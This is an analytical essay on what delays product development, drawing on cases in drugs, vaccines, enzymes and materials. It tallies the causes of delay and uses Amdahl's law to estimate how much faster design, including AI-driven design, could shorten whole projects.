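Manufacturing also took time, even though both companies could start with existing plants. At Pfizer's site in Ringaskiddy, Ireland, a team aimed to make 40 tonnes of nirmatrelvir in a year. The team's leader had never produced more than a tenth of that amount in any earlier project (Pfizer). Most of the 20 million courses the US government ordered could not arrive until 2022, after authorisation.

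Some treatments were slow to reach authorisation even during the Covid-19 emergency. The 14 treatments that Katayama and Shikano studied were authorised between 92 and 1,154 days after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. The fastest, remdesivir, had already been in human trials for Ebola. Nirmatrelvir took 692 days, and 383 of those passed before Pfizer registered its first trial. Tocilizumab, an arthritis drug, entered Covid-19 trials early, but inconsistent results delayed the application. The treatments did not all have equal funding, but the wide range suggests that earlier research and clear trial results mattered a great deal even in an emergency. The study leaves out treatments that were never authorised, so it can't show how often urgent projects failed.

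### Were these unusually favourable cases?

Moderna and Pfizer had several advantages that most developers lack. Earlier work on related viruses had shown them which protein to target. They could see within weeks whether a volunteer fell ill or a patient recovered. COVID-19 was so common that they could recruit quickly and count enough cases in a few months. Mikael Dolsten, Pfizer's chief scientist, said that a drug like nirmatrelvir would normally take 8–10 years (quoted in *A tale of two antiviral targets*, 2021).

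MERS shows what can happen without the last of these advantages. It kills over 30% of the people known to have caught it, and researchers stabilised its spike protein before that of the Covid-19 virus. But it causes only sporadic outbreaks, so a company would have trouble both proving that a vaccine prevents disease and selling it. In 2026, *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine* still described a MERS vaccine as something to be developed, and its own candidate had been tested only in animals.

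The objection is a good reason not to expect other projects to finish in 11 or 17 months, but the evidence that ordinary projects spend much of their time waiting still holds. Pfizer's 13-week scale-up, for example, did not depend on how many people were infected. The advantages matter more for testing. Katayama and Shikano note that all the treatments they studied were for short illnesses, and that drugs taken for years would probably follow a different timetable.

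The difference is even greater for products that have to last. Moderna could make up for a short trial by recruiting more people because it was counting events that happened within weeks. Following 30,000 people for two months provides 5,000 person-years of evidence. A solar company that tested 150 perovskite panels outdoors for two months would collect 25 panel-years of evidence, but it still wouldn't know how any panel would perform in its twenty-fifth year.

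## What happened where design tools improved sharply?

Computers have greatly shortened some kinds of molecular design, but the testing that follows still takes years. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, took about 18 months to go from choosing a target protein to choosing rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs. The drug's main trial is not due to give results until October 2029. Computers can now design enzymes that once would have taken years of laboratory evolution to produce. A robotic laboratory made 41 compounds in 17 days, though critics concluded that none of them was new.

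These cases come closest to natural experiments on the effect of better design tools, because people were doing similar tasks before and after the tools improved. But the later designers also had more data, more money and earlier products to learn from, which makes the effect of the tools hard to isolate.

### Rentosertib: 18 months to a candidate

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis fills the lungs with scar tissue, and untreated patients live for a median of two to three years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico looked for a new treatment. A program called PandaOmics ranked proteins as possible drug targets, using data from patients' tissue and the text of papers, trial records and grant applications. The team had tested the method by training its models on data from before a certain date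 and checking whether they predicted which proteins drug companies later pursued.

The researchers limited the program's search to certain kinds of protein, mainly kinases that a small molecule could block and that few people had studied for this lung disease. The program ranked a kinase called TNIK first. Cancer researchers already knew TNIK well, but nobody had studied it as a target for this disease.

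A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit TNIK's ATP pocket, the kind of pocket that imatinib blocks in another kinase. Crystallographers had already published structures of TNIK bound to two earlier inhibitors, so the program started with far better information than Cushman and Ondetti had about ACE. The researchers specified molecules that would bond to a particular point at the edge of the pocket and fill a cavity behind it. That cavity varies more between kinases, so filling it should make a drug more selective.

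The first compounds bound tightly to TNIK but would have made poor drugs. Liver extracts broke them down quickly, they barely dissolved in water, and they interfered with liver enzymes that clear other drugs. Chemists had to rework them to get rentosertib. Saquinavir, an earlier drug, had also bound its target well but was poorly absorbed. Insilico, however, found and fixed the problem before testing its drug in people.

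Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* says companies normally take 2.5 to 4 years to get from the start of a project to a candidate, and that Insilico's own average has fallen to 13 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives the usual time as three to five years. Rentosertib took 18 months, which is one to three and a half years faster. These comparisons are loose, since a company can choose which date counts as the start of its project and the industry's average includes harder targets. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* puts the cost at about $150,000, but warns that both the cost and the 18 months are the industry's own figures.

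Captopril's designers also took 18 months, working with pencil and paper. But they already knew they wanted to block the enzyme ACE and had seven years of work on it to draw on, while Insilico's 18 months include choosing its target, TNIK.

### What has happened to rentosertib since?

Insilico says it took 30 months to get from the start of the project to clinical testing. The first trials, in healthy volunteers, found no serious problems. The table shows how long the later steps have taken.

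| Step | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | – | about 18 |
| Phase 2a, first patient to last | June 2023 – August 2024 | 14 |
| Interval before phase 3 | August 2024 – September 2026 | 25 |
| Phase 3, first patient to main results | September 2026 – October 2029 (estimate) | 37 |

The 25-month interval between the two trials was longer than the whole design stage. Insilico was running a similar phase 2a trial in the United States for part of that time, but it has not explained how much of the interval was spent on preparation, funding or discussions with regulators.

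In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was how much air a patient could force out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres (interval −116.1 to 75.6) in the 17 on placebo.

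This is encouraging, because existing drugs only slow the decline. But the groups were tiny. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a difference between drug and placebo of anywhere from about −10 to +250 millilitres, so chance could explain it. Twelve weeks is also a short time in a disease that progresses over years. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports rare side effects, including liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

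The phase 3 trial of rentosertib should settle the matter. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose. The trial will compare the drug with placebo in 320 patients for 52 weeks. Respiratory Therapy says it will run at 47 centres in China and measure the yearly decline in lung capacity.

Most of the 37 months will go on finding and treating patients. Phase 2a took nine months to enrol its 71 patients. If each centre recruits at the same rate, phase 3 will need about 19 months to enrol 320. The last patient must then take the drug for a year, which brings the total to about 31 months before the data analysis. The October 2029 estimate comes from the trial's registry entry, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). One lead investigator expects approval three to four years after phase 3 starts if all goes well.

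### Zasocitinib: a better drug, but not a quicker one

Zasocitinib is further along. It treats psoriasis, which causes scaly patches on the skin, by blocking TYK2, a kinase that passes on immune signals. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics designed it using physics-based simulation, which estimates how strongly a molecule will bind by calculating the forces between its atoms and the protein's. Nimbus combined this with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds.

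| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Founders start Nimbus to put computational chemistry first in drug design |
| 2020 | Nimbus identifies the compound |
| 2022 | Takeda, a Japanese drug company, agrees to buy it |
| December 2025 | Takeda reports that two phase 3 trials met their goals |
| June 2026 | Takeda reports that it beat a rival drug |
| September 2026 | The FDA accepts the application for priority review |
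| March 2027 | FDA decision due |

The founding date comes from Keiper (2023), then chief executive of Nimbus, who said the company was 14 years old and that investors had put in more than $400 million. BioPharma Dive reports that Takeda paid $4 billion upfront after seeing the phase 2b data. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March as the expected date of the decision.

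If the FDA approves zasocitinib then, the drug will have taken six to seven years to go from molecule to approval. Captopril took almost six. Zasocitinib had to go through more trials, so the comparison doesn't show that companies have become slower, but better design has not visibly shortened this stage.

It does seem to have produced a better molecule. Bristol Myers Squibb already sold a TYK2 inhibitor, deucravacitinib, which binds to the same regulatory part of the enzyme. The company's chemists had developed it in a more traditional way. *Probing Allosteric Kinase Modulators as Next Game-Changers in Fighting Neurodegeneration* describes how they screened a large collection of compounds, found one that was potent but unselective, and improved it step by step. For example, adding a small carbon group made it much more selective, because the group fits a gap that only a few other kinases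 have.

*EADV 2026* (Campbell, 2026) reports a trial comparing the two drugs in 606 adults. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of those on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 13.9% of those on deucravacitinib. A likely reason is that zasocitinib blocks TYK2 more fully at the dose patients take. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, one of zasocitinib's developers gives estimates of 91% inhibition over a day for that drug and 24% for deucravacitinib.

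Few designed molecules have been tested so directly against a conventional rival, but the design tools may not fully explain the result. Deucravacitinib reached the market in 2022, so another company's drug for the same target was already far along in development while Nimbus was working on its own, and Nimbus had that molecule to beat. The trial also compared particular doses (30 milligrams against 6), and a higher dose of the older drug might have worked better or caused more side effects.

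Zasocitinib needed large trials despite its strong effect. In the two main phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on placebo. A few dozen patients would have been enough to show a difference that large, but Takeda also had to look for uncommon side effects and show that the benefit lasted. Its phase 3 results come from nearly 3,000 patients, some of whom it followed for a year.

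#### Is it "AI-designed"?

The trade press often calls zasocitinib an AI drug. BioSpace describes it as designed with AI, and Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI let the researchers design and screen far more compounds.

Nimbus is more cautious. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, declined to call zasocitinib the first approved AI drug because the compound dates from 2020, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Other sceptics point out that biologists had chosen the target long before and that much of the computing was physics-based simulation, with machine learning in a supporting role. Under a strict definition that requires AI to choose both the target and the molecule, rentosertib counts as an AI drug but zasocitinib doesn't.

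Whether the two drugs are labeled "AI drugs" matters little when measuring how long design takes, because both came from far more powerful calculation than chemists had in the 1970s. But the label does affect any count of how often "AI drugs" succeed.

### Do such drugs succeed more often?

The best-known count comes from *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (2024), in which Meier, Markey and van Langen analyze companies built around AI. They present the analysis as the first of its kind. They found that AI-discovered drugs had a success rate of 80–90% in phase 1 and about 40% in phase 2. The FDA says that about 70% of all drugs move on from phase 1 and about 33% from phase 2.

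Only 24 drugs had completed phase 1, of which 21 succeeded, and only ten had completed phase 2, of which four succeeded. With samples this small, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97% in phase 1 and from 12% to 74% in phase 2. The phase 1 result is weak evidence of an improvement, while the phase 2 result is compatible with a large improvement, no change, or a decline.

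A gap between the phases could arise because phase 1 mainly tests whether people can safely take a drug and absorb enough of it, which depends on properties of the molecule that chemists can increasingly predict. Phase 2 tests whether blocking the chosen protein helps patients, so even a perfect inhibitor would fail if it blocked the wrong protein. Companies may also have started with well-understood targets and familiar kinds of molecule, which would raise the phase 1 success rate even without AI.

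Later results have been broadly similar. PharmaVoice also finds that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, but that the advantage might not last. The setbacks it lists include Verge Genomics's drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, which got no further than phase 1, and Recursion's cuts to its list of drugs after disappointing results. As of 18 November 2026, no drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval.

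More evidence will take years to arrive. Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise an antibody intended to treat severe asthma with only one dose every six months. The company began phase 3 dosing in January 2026 and plans to enrol 786 people in each of two trials, but the main results are not expected before late 2028.

Some of the successes will also be weak evidence about design. Recursion's drug for a disease that causes hundreds of growths in the bowel reduced the growths by a median of 43% in three months. Takeda had made the molecule, and Recursion used AI to find a disease to try it on.

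### Enzymes that no longer need years of evolution

Enzyme designers can test a design in days, so improvements in their tools show up much sooner. They often test their methods on the Kemp elimination, a reaction in which a base removes a hydrogen ion from a small ring-shaped molecule and the ring opens. No natural enzyme is known to have evolved for this reaction, so designers can't copy one.

Two numbers describe how good an enzyme is. The rate at which each enzyme molecule works is:

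v = k_cat · S / (K_M + S)

Here S is the concentration of the starting material, k_cat is the highest rate the enzyme can reach, and K_M is the concentration at which it works at half that rate. When the starting material is scarce, the rate is roughly S times k_cat/K_M, so chemists call this ratio the enzyme's efficiency.

Röthlisberger, Khersonsky and colleagues (2008), in *Kemp elimination catalysts by computational enzyme design*, calculated how to arrange a few amino acids around the reacting molecule and then searched for known proteins that could hold them in place. They made 59 designs, and eight worked, all weakly. The researchers then used laboratory evolution, repeatedly introducing random mutations, testing the variants and keeping the best. Seven rounds made one design about 200 times as efficient.

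Blomberg, Kries and colleagues used laboratory evolution to improve another designed enzyme much further in *Precision is essential for efficient catalysis in an evolved Kemp eliminase* (2013). Listov, Vos and colleagues then produced efficient enzymes without evolution in *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes* (2025). They built new proteins from fragments of natural ones and chose the amino acids throughout computationally, so that the whole protein was stable and held the active site firmly. They tested dozens of designs, whereas evolution can require testing thousands of variants.

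| Enzyme | Laboratory evolution? | Highest rate (per second) | Efficiency (per molar per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original design, 2008 | No | 0.3 | 160 |
| Evolved design, 2008 | Yes | 1.4 | 2,600 |
| Evolved design, 2013 | Yes | 700 | 230,000 |
| First successful series, 2025 | No | 2.8 | 12,700 |
| Improved design, 2025 | No | 30 | over 100,000 |

Between 2008 and 2025, the efficiency of the best purely computed enzyme in the table rose more than 600-fold and reached the range of ordinary natural enzymes. This is strong evidence that better design can replace much trial and error. Some was still needed, because most designs did not work well and the team had to make them to find out which did. The evolved enzyme of 2013 still had a much higher top rate.

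The designers of 2025 had learned from their predecessors' failures and from the structures of evolved enzymes, so part of the improvement came from 17 years of experiments, not from better software. The Kemp elimination has no industrial use. A company that wanted an enzyme for a factory would also need to know whether it could be made cheaply and would last for months in the reactor.

### A laboratory without chemists

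In materials science, there are now more designs than laboratories can make. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, predicted about 381,000 new crystals that should be stable. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California built the A-Lab to speed up the making of new materials. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays, and software selects what to try next.

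*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds (71%) in 17 days. Software trained on published recipes proposed the first recipes to try, and most of the successes came from these. If they produced too little of the target, another program used the results to suggest a different recipe. Only a little over a third of all the recipes worked, and the most common cause of failure was that the ingredients reacted too slowly.

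In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They had two main objections. The software's analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable, so it was often unclear what the robots had made. The predictions also gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas in real crystals two elements often share positions at random. Many of the supposedly new, ordered compounds were probably known disordered ones.

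The criticism damages the claim of discovery more than the claim of speed, since the robots did carry out a large number of reactions in 17 days. But a fast laboratory is much less useful if nobody can trust the identification of its products, and checking each X-ray pattern by hand becomes the new bottleneck.

The same difficulty came up when Microsoft researchers tested a program that designs crystals with chosen properties. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) report in *A generative model for inorganic materials design* that they made one of the program's proposed materials, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and that its stiffness was within 20% of the target. The sample was disordered, and a critic argued that chemists had reported the same material in the 1970s. The program predicted a useful property fairly well, but it is unclear whether the material was new.

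*AI4X Roadmap* (Dale, Kazeev and colleagues, 2025) calls for programs that propose materials people can make, instead of idealised crystals, and for closer links between simulation and experiment. It also names data, methods and infrastructure as bottlenecks. Some of these are design problems. A program that accounted for disorder and reaction rates would propose fewer materials that turn out to be already known or impossible to make.

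Faster design alone could just leave more designs waiting to be made. At the A-Lab's reported pace of 41 compounds in 17 days, one laboratory would need more than 400 years to make all 381,000 of DeepMind's crystals. More laboratories would help, and so would choosing better which crystals to make. The search for a propane catalyst described earlier needed fewer than 100 experiments because theorists chose them carefully.

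### Are untested ideas piling up?

A survey suggests that the queue is growing in other fields too. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

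These are scientists' impressions, not measurements of project length. A longer backlog can be a good sign if it contains better ideas, because a scientist with 50 hypotheses can test just the five most promising. A quarter of the scientists reported a shorter backlog, which is a reason not to treat the bottleneck as fixed. AI may have helped them run experiments faster or rule out bad ideas without testing them.

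## Which causes of delay recur across the cases?

Missing scientific knowledge and slow testing are the most common causes of delay. Of the 15 projects in the table below, ten lost time because the design needed knowledge that nobody yet had, and nine because tests took a long time. Only three lost time on a design that people could have known was wrong. But some materials scientists argue that many late failures start when researchers design for the wrong property.

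### The table of causes

Each row covers the time from the concept to a reliable artifact, or to December 2026 if there isn't one. For medical products, this period ends with approval or emergency authorisation. A cause is major if it seems to have delayed the project for at least a quarter of the period, and minor if the delay seems shorter. In an unfinished project, a cause is also major if it alone would prevent a reliable product today. Causes can overlap, so a row can have several major entries.

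Three of the columns need a definition:

- "Missing knowledge" includes trial and error when nobody could have worked out the answer in advance.
- "Wrong design" means that people chose a poor design, or overlooked a good one, when they could have known better at the time.
- "Unforeseen failure" means that people made the thing as planned, but it then broke down or wore out.

| Project | Missing knowledge | Missing tools or inputs | Wrong design | Unforeseen failure | Scale-up | Test time | Money, demand or will |
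|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captopril (1967–1981) | Major | Minor | Minor | – | – | Major | Minor |
| Saquinavir (1985–1995) | Major? | – | – | – | – | Major | – |
| Imatinib (1986–2001) | Major | – | – | – | – | Minor? | Minor |
| Lithium-ion battery (1972–1991) | Major | Minor | Minor | Major | Minor | Minor | Major? |
| Ammonia synthesis (1907–1913) | Major | Minor | – | Minor? | Major | – | – |
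| Metathesis catalysts (1971–1995) | Major | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Platinum–yttrium (2009–) | – | Major | – | Major | Minor | – | – |
| Perovskite solar cells (2009–) | Minor | – | – | Major | Major | Major | – |
| DNA origami as a laboratory tool (1982–2006) | Major | Major? | Major | – | – | – | Minor |
| DNA origami as a medicine (2006–) | Minor | Major? | – | Major | Minor | – | Minor |
| Molecular motors (1999–) | Major | Minor | – | – | – | – | Major |
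| Moderna's vaccine (2020) | – | – | – | – | Minor | Major | – |
| Nirmatrelvir (2020–2021) | – | – | – | – | Minor | Major | – |
| Rentosertib (in phase 3) | – | – | – | – | – | Major | Minor? |
| Zasocitinib (2020–) | – | – | – | – | – | Major | – |

The question marks show where the histories leave room for a different answer:

- Saquinavir's chemists took five years to report the molecule, but it is unclear how much of this they spent learning about the enzyme.
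- Imatinib's trials took less than a quarter of its 15 years. Testing would count as major if safety tests filled much of the two years before the trials.
- Exxon may have dropped its lithium battery because the market was too small or because the battery was unsafe.
- BASF's burst reactor tubes could count as a scale-up problem.
- Synthetic DNA was expensive before the mid-1990s, but nobody had thought of origami then, so the price may not have delayed it.
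- Until 2026 researchers had no easy way to tell whether origami was still intact in an animal. They might not have reached patients sooner with one.
- Insilico has not explained the 25 months between rentosertib's two main trials.

The choice of dates also affects which causes appear in the table. Nirmatrelvir's row starts in 2020. If it started in 2003, when Pfizer first worked on this kind of drug, lack of demand would be the largest cause of delay by far. The end dates exclude failures after approval, such as the appearance of ritonavir's new crystal form. Hanney and colleagues studied seven medical interventions in much more detail and still found it difficult to generalise about what caused the delays. The table is therefore better for spotting broad patterns than for comparing two projects.

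### Which causes go with which field?

Missing knowledge is a major cause of delay in eight projects and affects every field. The table doesn't list it for the two Covid-19 products or the two computer-designed drugs, because their designers started with a well-studied target or a technology that already worked. If these rows started earlier, they would include some of the time that earlier researchers spent acquiring that knowledge.

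Test time mainly delayed drugs and vaccines. All seven have an entry for it, and six of those entries are major. The only other major entry is for perovskite panels, which take a long time to test because buyers expect them to last for decades. By contrast, a chemist can usually find out within days whether a metathesis catalyst works.

Unforeseen failure is a major cause of delay for four products: the lithium-ion battery, platinum–yttrium, perovskite cells and origami medicines. All four have to last a long time in damaging conditions, such as repeated charging, acid, sunlight or blood. Researchers could often predict how well these materials would work when new, but not how they would wear out.

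Money, demand or will appears in seven rows but is a major cause in only two. These counts probably understate its importance, because a project that runs out of money often leaves no product for historians to write about. Wrong design is probably undercounted too. Historians can tell that DNA researchers had overlooked origami because Rothemund eventually thought of it, but they can't count the good designs that nobody has noticed yet.

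Missing knowledge usually causes the first delays, followed by failures, scale-up and long tests. This order is partly unavoidable, since nobody can scale up a product before choosing what to make. Unfinished projects may therefore have more causes of delay ahead of them. Molecular motors, for example, have no entry for scale-up because nobody has yet needed to mass-produce one. Missing knowledge can also cause delays late in a project, as it did when battery makers needed a solvent that would not destroy graphite.

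### Has faster discovery brought products sooner?

Spurgeon and colleagues say that researchers can now discover materials for energy technologies 10 to 100 times faster than before, but that the time from laboratory to market has not fallen in proportion. Their paper, a perspective that followed a May 2025 workshop in Colorado, measures neither change, so it is better evidence of what specialists believe than of how long the delays are.

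Measured speed-ups in the laboratory are smaller. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed automated laboratories like the A-Lab and found a median speed-up of sixfold over a reference method of choosing experiments. The speed-up tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust. The figure of 10 to 100 could still be right for discovery as a whole, since computers have also made it much faster to screen materials before anyone makes them.

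Even a hundredfold speed-up in discovery might not save much time overall. In a 2018 study for NIST, *Economic Analysis of National Needs for Technology Infrastructure*, Scott, Walsh and colleagues interviewed more than 120 industry experts about developing new materials. The table gives the experts' average estimates. The last column assumes that companies had better shared data, models and facilities for trial production.

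| Stage | Years | Cost per year (design = 1) | Projects that reach the next stage | Years with better shared resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2.6 | 1 | 29% | 1.4 |
| Development | 3.0 | 3.9 | 48% | 2.0 |
| Manufacturing | 2.0 | 16.5 | 72% | 1.4 |
| Deployment | 2.5 | 11.9 | – | 1.8 |

If design became ten times faster and nothing else changed, the total would fall from about 10.2 years to about 7.9. If design became a hundred times faster, the total would be about 7.6 years. The experts thought better shared resources could nearly halve the design stage but would shorten each later stage by only about 30%.

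Only about one project in ten gets through all four stages, so companies pay for many designs they never sell. Even so, design accounts for only 19% of total spending. The expensive decisions come later, when a company has to build a production line for a material that may still fail.

Some signs suggest that better data and modelling have shortened whole projects. NIST's *Data Driven* reports that General Electric used them to make new alloys for jet engines in nine years instead of the usual 15, and that the metals in Apple watches were ready for the market in about two years. NIST promotes these methods, so it may have picked the most impressive examples. Even so, General Electric's six-year reduction is much larger than the design stage alone would explain, according to the experts' estimates.

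### The proxy problem

Spurgeon and colleagues blame much of the gap on what they call the proxy problem. Researchers improve properties that are easy to measure and compare, such as a catalyst's activity, instead of those a product needs. Journals and funders reward records and novelty, so researchers have little reason to stop.

Power electronics provides a simple example. Researchers often rank semiconductors for high-power devices by Baliga's figure of merit:

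B = ε · μ · E³

Here ε is the material's dielectric constant, μ measures how easily electrons move through it, and E is the electric field it can withstand before it breaks down. A material that withstands twice the field scores eight times as high. But the formula leaves out how well the material conducts heat, so a semiconductor with a record score could still overheat in a real device. It also leaves out how easily manufacturers can dope the material, which means adding impurities to control its electrical conductivity.

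Spurgeon and colleagues imagine a team that spends years finding a material with ten times the usual score. A start-up then discovers that it can't make large wafers of good enough quality, and needs another five years to bring the material to market, if it succeeds at all. A team that considered heat, doping and manufacturing cost from the start might improve performance only threefold but have packaged prototypes within 18 months. The numbers are invented to illustrate the argument, so they do not show how much time this approach would save.

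Some problems are hard to see when researchers study a material on its own. The researchers may have made it with equipment that has no industrial equivalent. A recipe that is cheap for a few milligrams may need a large share of the world's supply of some element at factory scale. The process that adds the next layer of a device may also damage the material. *The Future of Computing for Materials Science Challenges* (2026) gives the example of an alloy that passes its laboratory tests but develops defects during machining or heat treatment.

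Because of the proxy problem, some delays in the "scale-up" and "unforeseen failure" columns may be design mistakes. Platinum–yttrium might be one, although researchers did try to predict its durability as well as its activity. Researchers can't stop using proxies, because nobody can run a 25-year test on every candidate for a solar panel. Spurgeon and colleagues accept that researchers have to predict durability and check their models against experience in production. Choosing a better proxy often requires knowledge that nobody has yet.

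Spurgeon and colleagues want researchers to consider design, manufacturing and cost together instead of one after another. NIST's 2016 framework expressed scepticism about a similar proposal and reported that real projects were closer to sequential. BASF and Pfizer did overlap these stages, but both had far more money and staff than most developers.

### Laboratory records and commercial products

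Spurgeon and colleagues also compare the theoretical performance limit, the laboratory record and the performance of commercial products for solar cells, batteries and power electronics. They report that the gap between the record and commercial products is often much larger than the gap between the limit and the record. Technologies with a large gap between record and product tend to have a smaller share of the market.

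The technologies with the best laboratory results have not always sold best. The record efficiency of cadmium telluride solar cells is well below the theoretical limit, but commercial panels perform nearly as well as the best cells, and they sell despite strong competition from silicon. Gallium arsenide and perovskite cells come closer to their limits in the laboratory but have little of the market. In power electronics, silicon carbide outsells gallium nitride, although gallium nitride holds the better records. Silicon devices, which have about 80% of that market, exceed their supposed theoretical limit because engineers found a different internal structure.

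The comparison supports the claim that a record is a poor guide to commercial success. It is weaker evidence that closing the gap leads to sales. Sales could instead help close the gap, because companies that already sell a product have money and production experience to improve it. Silicon has benefited from both for decades. The comparison also covers only a few technologies, and price could explain much of the difference in their sales.

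### Paying for a material and finding its first market

A new material can work well and still have no obvious buyer. Maine and Garnsey (2005), in *Commercializing Generic Technology*, interviewed ten companies developing advanced materials around Boston. Seven named lack of finance as the main barrier to growth, and six were waiting for other people's inventions before they could sell at least one of their products. All ten companies still existed in 2005, so the study leaves out any that these problems had already put out of business.

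Laboratory research is often a tiny part of the cost of bringing a product to market. DuPont spent $5.7 million on laboratory research for Kevlar, a strong, light fibre. It then spent $32 million on a pilot plant, more than $300 million on a commercial plant and about $150 million on marketing, sales and distribution. The company hoped Kevlar would replace the steel belts in tyres, but never got production costs close to its target. Kevlar sold widely only after designers found uses for it in body armour and fibre-optic cables.

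Investors find it hard to tell whether a material will have a profitable use. Bryce Meredig of Citrine Informatics, which sells software for developing materials, said that an investor could put $100 million into a materials company over ten years before finding out, compared with perhaps $1 million over a year or two for a software company (quoted in *From academic discovery to industrial applications*). The most profitable uses can also be the slowest to enter. Works in Progress' *Getting materials out of the lab* explains that they usually require more certification, and that start-ups often run out of money while trying to get it.

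Having many possible uses can make it harder to settle on one, because each may need different tests, prototypes and partners. Hyperion Catalysis, the oldest company in Maine and Garnsey's study, started in the early 1980s and had learned to make carbon nanotubes in large quantities by 1989. It considered cars, aircraft and energy storage, but did not know which to choose. A plastics supplier then approached it because plastic fuel lines needed to conduct electricity to be safe. Hyperion made its first sales in 1992, after three more years of development. Its marketing director credited the company's success to choosing "mundane applications", where the nanotubes could improve an existing product.

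Customers can be slow to adopt a new material even after its first sale. A carmaker may wait about three years for its next model before adopting one, and an aircraft manufacturer may wait up to 30. Maine and Garnsey report that Kevlar took 17 years to reach half of its peak annual sales, Teflon 31, carbon fibre 34 and polypropylene 37. Most rows in the table of causes end before this stage. If they continued to wide use, lack of demand would be a major cause much more often.

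## Would greater design intelligence have removed the delays?

Instant design would have greatly shortened some projects and barely changed others. If Squibb had found captopril instantly, the project would have taken about 5.5 years instead of 14. Moderna would have saved two days out of more than 11 months. But a better designer might also need fewer experiments. People who expect an AI to develop nanotechnology quickly disagree with skeptics mainly about how many experiments it could avoid.

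### How much time could faster design save?

Suppose design takes up a fraction p of a project and becomes s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project speeds up by a factor of:

S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with a shopping trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their online supplement. A shopper spends two hours travelling on horseback and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from three hours to 1 hour 12 minutes, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. No car could cut it below an hour, because choosing the groceries would still take that long.

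| Project | Total time | Design time | Speed-up if design is 10 times faster | Speed-up if design is instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captopril, counting everything before the compound | 14 years | 8.5 years | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Captopril, counting only the final design work | 14 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| A typical new material (the NIST experts' estimates) | 10.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 | 1.3 |
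| Moderna's vaccine, from the virus's sequence to authorisation | 342 days | 2 days | 1.005 | 1.006 |

The first row overstates the time a better designer could have saved. *Design of angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors* reports that when the captopril project began in 1967, researchers did not even know whether ACE cut chains in the middle or only near the end. Much of the 8.5 years was spent on experiments to answer such questions. The second row counts only the last 18 months before the compound, which also included laboratory tests.

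The vaccine's figure depends heavily on the start date. The US government's infectious disease institute (NIAID, 2022) dates the optimisation of lipid nanoparticles for mRNA to 2015, ten years after the paper on modified nucleosides. Designing a good nanoparticle in 2005 might have saved several years, but the table would not show that saving.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that better design has no effect on the rest of the project. To relax this assumption, let r be the fraction of the other work that better design makes unnecessary:

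S = 1 / [(1 − p)(1 − r) + p/s]

Instant design alone would have made the captopril project 2.5 times as fast. If it had also removed a quarter of the work after the drug's discovery, the project would have gone 3.4 times as fast. Designing Moderna's vaccine took only two days, but removing half of the other work would have doubled that project's speed.

Better design can also save time by preventing failures. Suppose a team tests one design at a time, each test takes two years, and one design in five works. The team will need an average of ten years to find one that works. If a better designer raises the success rate to one in two, the average falls to four years, even though each test still takes two years.

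Nobody has measured r for a designer much more capable than people. It also can't be inferred from a project's speed, because money and permission can speed up a project too. In 2020, for example, Pfizer and Moderna cut much of the waiting without becoming better designers.

### The case for replacing experiments with thought

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a fast thinker would sometimes have to wait for experiments, but they expect it to find ways to wait less. Researchers in earlier sections had already used several of the methods they list:

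- **Work out the answer from existing data.** Cushman and Ondetti inferred the shape of ACE's active site from a different enzyme.
- **Find a faster test that is just as reliable.** Cushman replaced a laborious test on muscle with a measurement of light.
- **Run many tests at once.** BASF kept 24 small reactors going day and night.
- **Build something that works whichever answer is right.** Bosch never found a lining that would hold hydrogen in, so he drilled holes in the outer jacket to let it out.

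Another suggestion is to combine several questions in one complicated experiment, which would suit a mind that can easily untangle the results. The historical examples show that these methods work, but not how much more a superintelligence could get out of them, since good researchers already use them.

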